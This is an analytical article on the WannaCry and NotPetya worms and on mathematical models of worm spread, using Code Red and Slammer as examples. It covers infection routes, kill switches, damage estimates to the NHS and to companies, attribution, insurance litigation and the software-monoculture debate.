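Computer owners had 59 days to install the patch. In England, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had emailed hospitals about it on 17 March and again on 28 April.

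The worm's authors probably had less time than that. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed Hutchins, mentions a February version and describes the original program as "humble ransomware". Unless the authors obtained the exploit before it leaked, they had about a month to turn that program into a worm.

### Why one exploit was enough

Each copy of WannaCry tried to break into other computers through the Windows file-sharing service, both on its local network and at random internet addresses. Rapid7 (2017), a security company that scans the internet, found more than 800,000 Windows devices that exposed this service to the internet. It cites an estimate that up to 30 per cent of them were vulnerable, which would be about 240,000.

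Once the worm had infected one of those devices, it could reach many computers in the same organisation that no outsider could. Firewalls often block file sharing from outside, but computers inside an organisation use it with one another all the time. In late May, Kryptos Logic saw one organisation go from a single infection to signs of at least 15,000 infected machines within a week.

The exploit did not work reliably. Kryptos Logic tested the worm in its laboratory and could confirm a new infection only on Windows 7, after several attempts. Windows XP either crashed or was unaffected. A Kaspersky study cited in Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* found that 98 per cent of affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1 per cent ran XP, although many people had blamed XP for the outbreak because Microsoft no longer patched it. Microsoft still supported Windows 7, so most victims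 could have installed the patch.

Nobody knows exactly how many computers WannaCry encrypted. *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the usual figure of more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Graham Cluley's *Windows XP ‘did not contribute much’ to WannaCry infection totals* gives 200,000 *organisations* in 150 countries, which looks like a mistake for 200,000 computers.

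Kryptos Logic had the best data, because infected computers contacted the domain that Hutchins had registered. But those contacts began only once the domain was live, so they exclude computers encrypted earlier. In May the company estimated the number of those at a few hundred thousand. In June its chief executive, extrapolating backwards from the speed of the attack, told the US Congress that it might be 1 to 2 million, according to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*. Armis' *WannaCry Two Years Later* (2019) cites a separate estimate of about 240,000 infected devices, which is closer to the company's first figure.

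### The domain check

When a copy of WannaCry started, it tried to connect to a long, nonsensical web address that nobody had registered. If the connection failed, the copy encrypted files and spread; otherwise, it quit.

Hutchins tells the story in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). After getting home at about 2:30 p.m., he obtained a copy of the worm, saw it look up an unregistered domain and promptly registered the domain. He had registered several thousand other such domains in the previous year, because a researcher who owns a domain that malware contacts can count the infected machines and warn their owners. This one cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report quoted by BGR.

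He then spent hours keeping his servers from overloading. At around 6:30 p.m. a colleague told him that registering the domain had caused the encryption, while a researcher at another company posted that it had stopped the worm. To find out who was right, Hutchins ran the worm with the domain reachable and then with the connection blocked. It encrypted his test files only in the second case. The National Audit Office dates the kill switch to that evening, but by Hutchins's account the domain was live earlier and its effect became clear only in the evening.

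### Why the check was there

The Guardian's explanation for the domain check was that the worm's creators wanted a way to stop it. Hutchins came to think that the check was a "badly thought out" attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for addresses that do not exist. Malware can therefore test for a sandbox by contacting a domain its author knows is unregistered, and quit if it gets a reply, before researchers can see what it does.

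Other malware had already used this trick. Necurs, for example, looked up five random domains and quit if they all led to the same address. WannaCry always used the same single domain, so once Hutchins had registered it, copies everywhere behaved as if they were in a sandbox.

Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory. He argues that it was common knowledge that somebody would soon register such a domain, and that there were much better ways to build a kill switch or detect a sandbox. He also rejects a third theory, that Hutchins had planted the check himself, which gained some followers after US authorities arrested him in August 2017 over an unrelated banking trojan. Grooten points out that anyone could have registered the domain first.

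His objection is persuasive only if the authors were competent, and their handling of ransom payments suggests they were not. The sandbox explanation is more likely, because it requires only a clumsy version of a known trick. An author who wanted a way to stop the worm had little reason to build one that any stranger could use. The code can't settle the question, because it shows what the check did but not what it was for. But if Hutchins is right, the authors never meant to limit WannaCry.

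### What the domain did not do

Registering the domain didn't help computers that WannaCry had already encrypted. It didn't fix the flaw either, so the worm could still break into an unpatched computer, but the new copy would contact the domain and quit.

The domain stopped the worm only on machines that could reach it. On a network without internet access, or behind a firewall that blocked the domain, the worm ran as if nobody had registered it. Kryptos Logic reports that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain, unknowingly putting their own users at greater risk. Hutchins credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with helping to prevent people from mistaking his servers for the criminals'. Disconnecting from the internet could keep a clean network clean, but, as with the Morris worm, it had a drawback, because it removed the domain's protection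 from a network where the worm was already running.

The domain also had to stay online. In the first days several attackers tried to overwhelm it with traffic, some using Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. If they had succeeded, any copy that started while the domain was down would have encrypted files.

Altered versions of the worm appeared within two days. Kaspersky's update of 15 May, carried by Information Security Buzz, describes one that contacted a different domain and had three known victims. Another had no domain check but did not seem to spread, possibly because of a bug. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017), published the same day, announced that the company had registered a domain used by a new version and that the domain was receiving about one connection a second.

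Kryptos Logic thinks someone with basic skills edited the original file, and notes that this person could just as easily have removed the check. The kill switch stayed effective partly because nobody quickly released a working version of WannaCry without it. It did not affect other worms that used the same exploit, such as NotPetya in June.

### Harm to the English health service

WannaCry's effect on England's National Health Service (NHS) is unusually well documented, although the NHS was not a specific target. The National Audit Office used reports from NHS organisations and an analysis of internet traffic to identify disruption at 80 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry had locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported no infection, but had shut down systems as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. The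 worm also infected 595 general practices.

Five hospitals diverted emergency patients, and at least 139 people with suspected cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments in the first week. It estimated the total at 19,494 by adding the follow-up appointments that would normally go with them. No organisation reported harm to a patient.

All the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7. According to the audit, proper firewall settings would have protected them even without the patch. NHS Digital had sent its two warnings but could not force trusts to act on them, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had done so. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

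*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) uses hospital records from April to June 2017 to estimate how much activity the attack displaced. It takes the change at infected trusts in the week from 12 May and subtracts the change at the others, to cancel out ordinary fluctuations affecting both groups.

| Measure at infected trusts | Difference during the week |
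|---|---|
| All admissions | 6% fewer |
| Emergency admissions | 4% fewer |
| Planned admissions | 9% fewer |
| Emergency department attendances | 6% fewer |
| Outpatient cancellations | about 13,500 more |
| Value of lost activity | £5.9 million (95% interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million) |

Across all trusts, total admissions did not differ significantly from an ordinary week, perhaps partly because some patients went to other hospitals. Those patients would also make the estimated loss at infected trusts too large, because they raised activity at the uninfected trusts used for comparison. Disruption at uninfected trusts would make the estimate too small.

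Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in deaths, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments and call mortality a crude measure of harm. Harm from a delayed cancer diagnosis, for example, would not appear in one week's figures. Hospitals whose computers were down may also have recorded less of what happened.

The health department's estimate of the cost, which Ghafur and colleagues cite, is much higher, at about £92 million. It consists of £73 million for recovering data and restoring systems and £19 million for lost output, based on an assumption that the attack disrupted 1 per cent of NHS services. The £5.9 million comes from observed activity but leaves out general practice and all repairs, so the two totals measure different things.

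### Whether it served its authors

WannaCry initially demanded $300 per computer. If the owners of 200,000 computers had all paid, the attackers would have collected $60 million. Bitcoin payments are public, and WannaCry's addresses received between $100,000 and $150,000 in the first three months, or about 0.2 per cent of that sum.

The worm directed almost all victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, so its creators had no dependable way to tell who had paid. Victims had little reason to pay once it became known that paying might not recover their files. NHS Digital advised trusts not to pay, and the audit reports that no NHS organisation paid.

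If the attackers wanted money, the worm's reach did them little good. A slower worm with a working payment system could have earned more from far fewer victims, and would have given researchers less reason to study it urgently. If they wanted disruption, the spread served them well and the payment system hardly mattered, but it is odd that they didn't release a corrected version. Kryptos Logic says they "all but abandoned the attack". The worm may have got out before it was finished, which would also explain the domain check, though there is no direct evidence of this.

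Identifying WannaCry's attackers doesn't settle their motive. The first public clue to their identity came from security researcher Neel Mehta, who noticed that the February 2017 version shared a function with Contopee, a program linked to the Lazarus group. Investigators had connected that group to North Korea and blamed it for both the destructive attack on Sony in 2014 and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, so its record is consistent with either disruption or money as the motive.

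The shared function disguised the program's traffic as ordinary encrypted web traffic. Kryptos Logic considered the method too peculiar to come from a common code library, but thought an outsider could have copied it by studying Lazarus's programs. The US and British governments publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, and in 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and the Sony attack. Those accusations make the link considerably stronger than the shared code does alone, although no trial has tested them.

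### Still circulating in 2026

Because the domain kept new copies from encrypting anything, many organisations didn't know they were infected. Kryptos Logic told Congress about a hospital on the US east coast where the domain stopped about 275,000 infection attempts over two days in June 2017. The company thought the hospital very likely still didn't know it was infected.

Kryptos Logic's December 2017 retrospective, also titled *WannaCry*, explained why the infections persisted. Many companies had never cleaned up or patched their machines, and cloud customers were still starting new machines from old copies of Windows. A newly installed computer could also be infected by a neighbouring machine before downloading its updates. A year later, the domain was still receiving over 17 million contacts a week from almost 640,000 internet addresses, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could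 still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*. The number of machines could be higher or lower, since many computers can share one address and one computer can use several over time.

In 2019, Armis used a different method, counting attacks on decoy computers it had set up on the internet, and estimated that about 145,000 devices were still infected. A machine that tries a random address every 1.5 seconds makes 57,600 attempts a day. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so 145,000 such machines would hit any given address about twice a day. The decoys detect only copies that are attacking, because those copies either could not reach the domain or did not check for it.

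Detections later fell from 233,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2021, according to IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* still lists WannaCry as the most common named ransomware family, behind only a generic label for unclassified programs. Of the 71,860 Kaspersky users who encountered ransomware that quarter, 7.14 per cent, or about 5,100, encountered WannaCry. These figures count attacks that Kaspersky's software detected on its customers' computers, so they show that copies still circulate but don't measure how many machines remain infected.

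## NotPetya: an attack on Ukraine that damaged companies worldwide

NotPetya is a Windows worm that broke out on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. It looked like Petya, a 2016 ransomware program, and displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had kept no way to restore the files it encrypted. Its main purpose was to disable computers in Ukraine, and the American, British and Australian governments later blamed Russia. The worm reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, and some of the companies it infected needed weeks to recover.

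### In through a tax program

Many companies in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. One was Merck, an American pharmaceutical company. Its internal report, which the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, quotes in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), describes the break-in:

1. Before 14 April 2017, the attackers gained access to the source code and update system of M.E.Doc's maker.
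2. They put a back door into updates, which customers then received in the usual way. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically.
3. Through the back door, the attackers could send commands to customers' computers and collect information from them. The traffic looked like routine checks for updates.
4. On 27 June, NotPetya arrived by way of the accounting software.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes two ways NotPetya spread inside a network. The worm used EternalBlue, the leaked exploit that WannaCry had also used, against computers without Microsoft's patch. It also collected administrators' passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to get into others. A computer with the patch, which would have protected it from WannaCry, could therefore still be infected by NotPetya if a neighbouring computer lacked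 the patch.

### Across borders on internal networks

NotPetya could spread from Ukraine to other countries through the internal networks that connected multinational companies' offices. From a Ukrainian office, it could reach computers at headquarters without having to break in from outside. Unlike WannaCry, it did not try random addresses across the internet.

At Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 computers within 90 seconds of the first infection, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. If the growth rate was steady over those first 90 seconds, the number of infected computers doubled about every seven seconds, which was too fast for anyone to notice the problem and disconnect an office.

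Companies with less connected networks had some protection. WPP, a British advertising group, lost only about $15 million. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the small loss to WPP's systems not being fully integrated. Reckitt Benckiser, a consumer goods company with little more than half of WPP's assets, lost $117 million.

Most infections were still in Ukraine. The antivirus company ESET put the share at 80 per cent, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents*. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) gives the same figure as Ukraine's share of the *damage*. That is probably a mistake, since published estimates put Ukraine's losses well below Merck's alone.

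### Maersk, FedEx and Merck

The computers, telephones and gate system stopped working at the terminals of the Danish shipping company Maersk in the Port of New York and New Jersey, and staff had to use paper documents. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Its volume fell by only 20 per cent during that time because employees handled the rest by hand.

NotPetya cost Maersk about $300 million, including lost revenue and system restoration. This was roughly 1 per cent of its revenue for the year. Afterwards the company was hiring 26 people a week and planned to have 4,500 to 5,000 IT employees within 18 months.

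FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary, TNT Express. Six weeks after the attack, TNT was still using manual processes and customers still faced delays. Merck had to interrupt manufacturing, research and sales, and could not supply vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It reported costs of about $670 million for 2017 and later claimed more than $1.4 billion in losses, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

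NotPetya also infected Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The U.S. Department of Justice says in the press release *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* that the group lost systems for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. The department called this a threat to public health, but the New Jersey court noted no evidence of injury or death from NotPetya.

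### Where the $10 billion comes from

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in *Wired*. The White House's public statement that February was less precise, putting the damage at billions of dollars and calling NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyber attack in history, according to *White House pins 'reckless' cyberattack on Russia* (Sobczak, 2018). On the same day, The Moscow Times (2018) gave an estimate of only $900 million.

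Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, accepts the $10 billion damage estimate but can trace only $4.9 billion of it. Crosignani and colleagues add up the losses reported by eight listed companies and get $1.8 billion.

| Losses, in billions of dollars | Irregular Warfare Initiative | Crosignani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 1.7 | 0.67 |
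| FedEx | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Maersk | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Other companies | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| Ukraine | up to 0.56 | not counted |
| **Total** | **4.9** | **1.8** |

Johansmeyer's figure for Merck comes from insurance data, while the lower figure covers only costs Merck reported for 2017. The lower total also leaves out some known victims, such as the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain, because the study lacked data on their customers and suppliers.

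Johansmeyer assumes that companies which published no loss lost very little, because large listed companies would have had to disclose a serious loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to private companies, hospitals or government agencies, so the true total could be well above $4.9 billion. Losses of several billion dollars are well supported, but the $10 billion figure is an official estimate published without its calculations, and nobody has reproduced it.

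Johansmeyer also estimates that NotPetya cost Russia perhaps $245 million, but this is little more than a guess. He assumes that Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, and Sberbank, a large bank, lost a fifth as much, relative to revenue, as Maersk and Merck did, and he admits that any such fraction is arbitrary. He concludes that spillover was small compared with the economies affected, and that governments should be less reluctant to use cyber operations. But a comparison with national income reflects little of the harm to a hospital that can't use its surgery systems for a week.

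### What the companies' customers lost

None of these tallies clearly includes losses at companies that depended on an infected supplier but were not infected themselves. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure those losses. They used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight listed companies.

They compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of firms in the same industry, country and size group that had no link to the eight. Their example is two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with Evergreen Marine. If weak demand hurts both in 2017, the comparison cancels this out and leaves the extra decline at Maersk's customer. The method works only if the two groups' profits would have moved alike without the attack, and they did follow similar trends before it.

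The customers' annual profits, as a share of total assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of the typical firm's profits. The drop was 2.9 points for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the infected company's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable drop. The attack had no significant effect on the infected companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Affected customers drew on their cash and borrowed more, which let them avoid cutting jobs or investment. Within six months they had also formed 13 to 15 per cent more relationships with new suppliers in the relevant industry than comparable firms.

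Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the infected companies' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the $1.8 billion that the infected companies reported. They call this estimate conservative. The journal version, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), repeats the four-fold ratio.

The finding that customers lost money is more reliable than this amount. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the real drop could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 2.5 points. The conversion into dollars also seems wrong. The $7.3 billion is 1.3 per cent of the affected customers' combined annual earnings, which the paper's averages imply were about $558 billion. But the estimated drop was 1.3 percentage points of their assets, which would come to nearly $120 billion.

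The larger figure is hard to believe because it would mean these companies lost about a fifth of their profits. The statistical estimate weights every firm equally, but the largest quarter of the customers held about 80 per cent of the assets, so the average effect may not apply to them. The indirect losses may well have exceeded the direct ones, but the four-to-one ratio is unreliable.

### A file that protected one computer

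On the day of the outbreak, security researchers found that NotPetya looked for a file with a particular name in the Windows folder and quit if it was there. The check was most likely meant to stop the program from running twice on the same computer. Anyone could protect a computer by creating an empty file with that name, much as administrators had blocked the Morris worm in 1988 by creating a directory.

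This could not stop the outbreak, because each copy of the worm checked for the file only on the computer it was running on. Every machine needed the file before the worm arrived, and the worm reached 20,000 machines on Merck's network within five minutes. The advice became public too late for most victims. By contrast, registering a single domain had been enough to halt most of the damage from WannaCry.

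### Error, indifference or punishment

The attackers behind NotPetya clearly meant to harm Ukraine, but it is less clear what they wanted or expected elsewhere. They may have failed to foresee the spread, foreseen it and not cared, or wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine.

In February 2018, the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and suggested that the attackers were indifferent to how far it spread. In *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the UK Foreign Office named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the primary targets and said that the worm spread further because of its "indiscriminate design". The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia's embassy in London replied that there was no evidence for the British accusation, according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls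 UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, though no trial has tested the accusations. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. It alleges that the group acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties" around the world. Fry and Rebo's *Summary* of the charges (2020) adds that the program was designed to spread to connected networks.

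The best evidence that NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine was an error is that it infected Russian companies, including Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz, which the attackers presumably did not want. But they almost certainly knew that foreign companies were at risk. Before releasing the worm, they could collect information from the systems of M.E.Doc's customers, so they could have seen that some belonged to multinationals. They also included no known check to confine the payload to Ukraine, although Stuxnet had carried a target check years earlier.

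The evidence that the attack was meant to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine is weaker. Ashmore writes in *Gavin Williamson accuses Russia of 'ripping up rule book' with cyber attacks* that it "also targeted" companies trading with Ukraine, such as Maersk. The Foreign Office said only that the worm's spread had affected other European and Russian businesses. Anyone who used M.E.Doc did business in Ukraine, so the list of victims would look much the same whether the attackers wanted to hurt these companies or simply didn't mind. Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns* reports that prosecutors allege some of the officers celebrated after the attack, but they would have had reason to celebrate the damage in Ukraine alone.

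Indifference to damage outside Ukraine explains the most evidence. It fits the choice of Ukrainian software to distribute the worm, the lack of limits on its spread, and the Russian victims, although some of the attackers may have welcomed the damage to foreign companies. On this explanation, NotPetya spread outside the country it targeted, but probably didn't do much more damage than the attackers were prepared to accept.

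### Whether insurers had to pay for it

If NotPetya was a Russian military operation, insurers had a possible reason not to pay for the damage. Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, with a total limit of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. Each policy excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, in peace or war. Most of the insurers rejected Merck's claim on this ground in 2018. Their consultant had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

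Merck won in the trial court in 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023, when about $700 million in coverage from eight insurers was still in dispute. The insurers argued that the word "hostile" in the exclusion covered any government action that showed ill will. The Appellate Division disagreed, because courts read exclusions narrowly and earlier cases had applied such clauses only to wars or other military action. It concluded that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a civilian software company and its civilian customers, even if a government was responsible.

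The ruling therefore did not depend on who had released NotPetya, and neither court decided that question. Because the ruling interprets an insurance contract, it is not evidence of what the attackers intended. The trial judge also noted that insurers knew about cyber attacks by states and could have changed their policy wording, but had left it much the same for years.

The insurers appealed again, but Merck settled with them in January 2024, just before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential. The food company Mondelez had already settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022. The Merck ruling was the first by an appeal court on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyber attack, according to K&L Gates' *After Important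 Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). Insurers were by then proposing new wording for war exclusions, so later policies might not cover a similar attack.

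## How fast and how far worms spread: models and measurements

Researchers modeled worm outbreaks with a standard equation from the study of infectious disease. It predicts how quickly a worm spreads through the machines it can infect. They checked it against two large outbreaks, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, and it fitted Code Red much better than Slammer.

### The spread equation

Staniford and colleagues use this form of the equation:

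da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and da/dt is how fast that share grows. K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is clean. The factor (1 − a) is the share still clean. As it shrinks, more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected.

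Early on, (1 − a) is close to 1 and the number of infected machines doubles at a regular interval, equal to 0.69/K. Growth in numbers is fastest when the worm has half the machines, and then it tails off. The result is an S-shaped curve:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where t is the time and T is the moment at which the worm reaches half of the vulnerable population.

For a worm that tries addresses at random, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) calculate K in *Internet Quarantine* by multiplying the number of attempts an infected machine makes per second by the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. That chance is the number of vulnerable machines divided by the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. A larger vulnerable population therefore makes a worm spread faster as well as farther.

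The table compares two worms, each starting from one infected machine among 75,000 vulnerable ones. The number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds for the first worm, the figure usually given for Slammer, and once a day for the second.

| Share infected | Machines | Doubling every 8.5 seconds | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 750 | 1.4 minutes | 9.6 days |
| 50% | 37,500 | 2.3 minutes | 16.2 days |
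| 90% | 67,500 | 2.7 minutes | 19.4 days |
| 99% | 74,250 | 3.2 minutes | 22.8 days |

Both worms eventually infect every vulnerable machine, but defenders have more time to respond to the slow one. Defenders who noticed the outbreak when 1 per cent of these machines were infected would have 56 seconds before the fast worm reached half of them, and more than six days before the slow one did.

### Code Red fits the curve

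Researchers measure an outbreak by watching blocks of internet addresses that no machine uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact such an address, so a machine that keeps doing so is probably searching for others to infect. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) used this method to count more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001.

A version of Code Red that appeared a week earlier had spread slowly because its random number generator always started from the same values. Every copy tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly found machines that were already infected or immune. The version of 19 July was almost identical but used different starting values on each machine. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

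Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to the hourly number of attempts arriving at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got K = 1.8 per hour. Moore and colleagues got 1.6 from their own count of infected addresses, which is close given how differently the two groups measured the outbreak. The real curve fell below the model near the top because some owners repaired or disconnected their machines that day and a date rule in the worm stopped it spreading at midnight.

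The equation fits the shape of the outbreak better than it accounts for the value of K. Infected machines each made about 11 attempts a second. At that rate, with 359,000 vulnerable machines, K should be about 3.3 per hour, roughly twice what either group found. Switched-off machines may account for part of the gap. Infections in August rose and fell with the working day, which suggests that many of the infected machines were office computers.

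The worm's return on 1 August is another reason not to read too much into K. Staniford and colleagues fitted a value of 0.7 and inferred that the number of vulnerable machines was less than 40 per cent of July's. But Moore and colleagues tested samples of the machines infected in July and found that owners had patched only 32 per cent before the worm came back. They also counted about 275,000 infected addresses on its first day back, 77 per cent of the July figure. Some internet providers had temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which would have slowed the worm without patching any machines.

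Counting addresses can overstate how many computers a worm has infected. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period, probably because many providers give a customer's computer a new address each time it connects.

### Slammer outgrows its network

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour. The true number was higher because a mistake in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses the researchers were monitoring.

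*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute, and converts this into the doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The conversion looks slightly wrong. One machine takes about 8.5 seconds to infect another, but the total doubles sooner because new victims start infecting machines during that time. The equation gives about 6 seconds. The 37 minutes published for Code Red seems to contain the same error and should be about 26. With the shorter doubling time, the worm in the example reaches half the machines in 1.6 minutes instead of 2.3, and people are too slow to respond in either case.

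Slammer followed the curve closely at first, then abruptly departed from it. After about three minutes its copies were making more than 55 million attempts a second, and the rate hardly rose after that. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, so network delays limited its speed, whereas Slammer was limited only by the capacity of the connections. Many copies were soon competing for the same capacity, and some networks shut down under the load. Each new infection then added less to the total rate than the one before it, but the equation assumes that every infected machine is equally effective. This is why the model reaches 90 per cent in less than three minutes, while the real worm may have taken up to ten.

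Because of the congestion, airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and data terminals failed at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

Within an hour, network operators at many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a port that few other programs needed. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

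A worm could probably spread much faster than Slammer did. Granneman, in *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a 2004 paper in which a simulated version of Slammer, whose author knew the vulnerable addresses in advance, infected 95 per cent of a million machines in about half a second. No real worm on record has come close to that speed.

### What sets a worm's reach

If nothing interrupts a worm, its final reach depends on how many machines have the flaw it exploits and whether it can get to them. Code Red found so many vulnerable machines partly because Windows could run web server software without the user's knowledge. Moore and colleagues suspect that this happened on many of the infected office computers.

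Patching reduces the number of vulnerable machines, but people do it slowly. The July outbreak of Code Red came 23 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. By 14 August, after worldwide news coverage, owners had patched about 66 per cent of the infected machines in Britain, 60 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in China.

Whether a worm can reach the remaining unpatched machines depends on how networks are connected. Two other worms of 2001 got past firewalls and then spread inside. Code Red II, which is unrelated to Code Red despite its name, aimed seven out of eight infection attempts at addresses similar to its host's, so a single infection behind a firewall could spread quickly to neighbouring machines. Nimda used at least five methods, including email, which many firewalls let through. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nimda's attempts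 rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

The equation also assumes that an infected machine stays infected, but restarting a computer removed Code Red. The computer could catch it again if its owner hadn't installed the patch. Some machines had the wrong date, so they kept spreading the worm when it should have been dormant, and it came back every month.

Conficker, a Windows worm first seen in November 2008, is the best-known example of long persistence. A month earlier, Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, but later versions also spread by USB stick and by guessing weak passwords, so the patch alone did not protect a computer. Security companies and domain registries worked together to keep its authors from using the domains that its copies contacted for instructions. This did not remove the worm from infected computers, and copies kept trying to infect others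 for years. Like WannaCry, it persisted because of neglected and unpatched machines.

### The argument about monoculture

If a worm's spread depends so much on how many machines share a flaw, one remedy is to make machines less alike. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists, made this case eight months after Slammer. Windows accounted for 94 per cent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, and the report compared this to planting a single crop everywhere.

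Their central point is that a second computer protects an organisation if the first one fails at random, but not if a worm can exploit the same flaw in both. Only a different kind of system would survive. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50 per cent of the installed machines in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted regulators to make Microsoft publish the technical details that competitors needed, so that customers could switch.

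A trade association that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case published the report, though it says the authors reached their conclusions independently. The report's weakest claim is that people should assume Windows has 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other systems. That range comes from estimates that Windows had four to six times as much code and a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size, not from a count of flaws.

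The technology writer Jon Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with the report that the dominance of Microsoft's software was a security risk to the whole world, but found the report itself "strangely unsatisfactory". Others doubted that real computers were similar enough to count as a monoculture. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published an exchange on that question between Dave Aucsmith and Geer, whose contribution was *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003).

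The spread equation supports part of the argument. Ohio State University escaped the Morris worm entirely because it had no computers the worm could infect, and a 50 per cent cap would similarly protect half the machines from a worm that can attack only one system. But Geer and colleagues overstate the benefit when they say the cap would make the monoculture risk moot. Everyone who uses the affected system would still be infected before anyone could react. In the example above, halving the vulnerable population to 37,500 also halves K, so the worm doubles every 17 seconds and has half of its possible victims after 4.3 minutes.

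Slammer also showed that a worm does not need very popular software. Attackers previously had little reason to target a flaw shared by 20,000 machines or fewer, because a random search would take too long to find them. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect such a population in under an hour. Software diversity therefore limits how much fails at once but doesn't protect any particular group of users. It also means that an organisation with two systems has two sets of patches to install.

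A vendor can also vary the copies of a single product. Microsoft planned to do this in Windows Vista by changing where programs sit in memory, so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. In a September 2006 interview with eWeek, Geer said that the risks of monoculture had not changed in three years, but that Microsoft's direction gave him a sense of "total vindication".

### How quickly defenders would have to react

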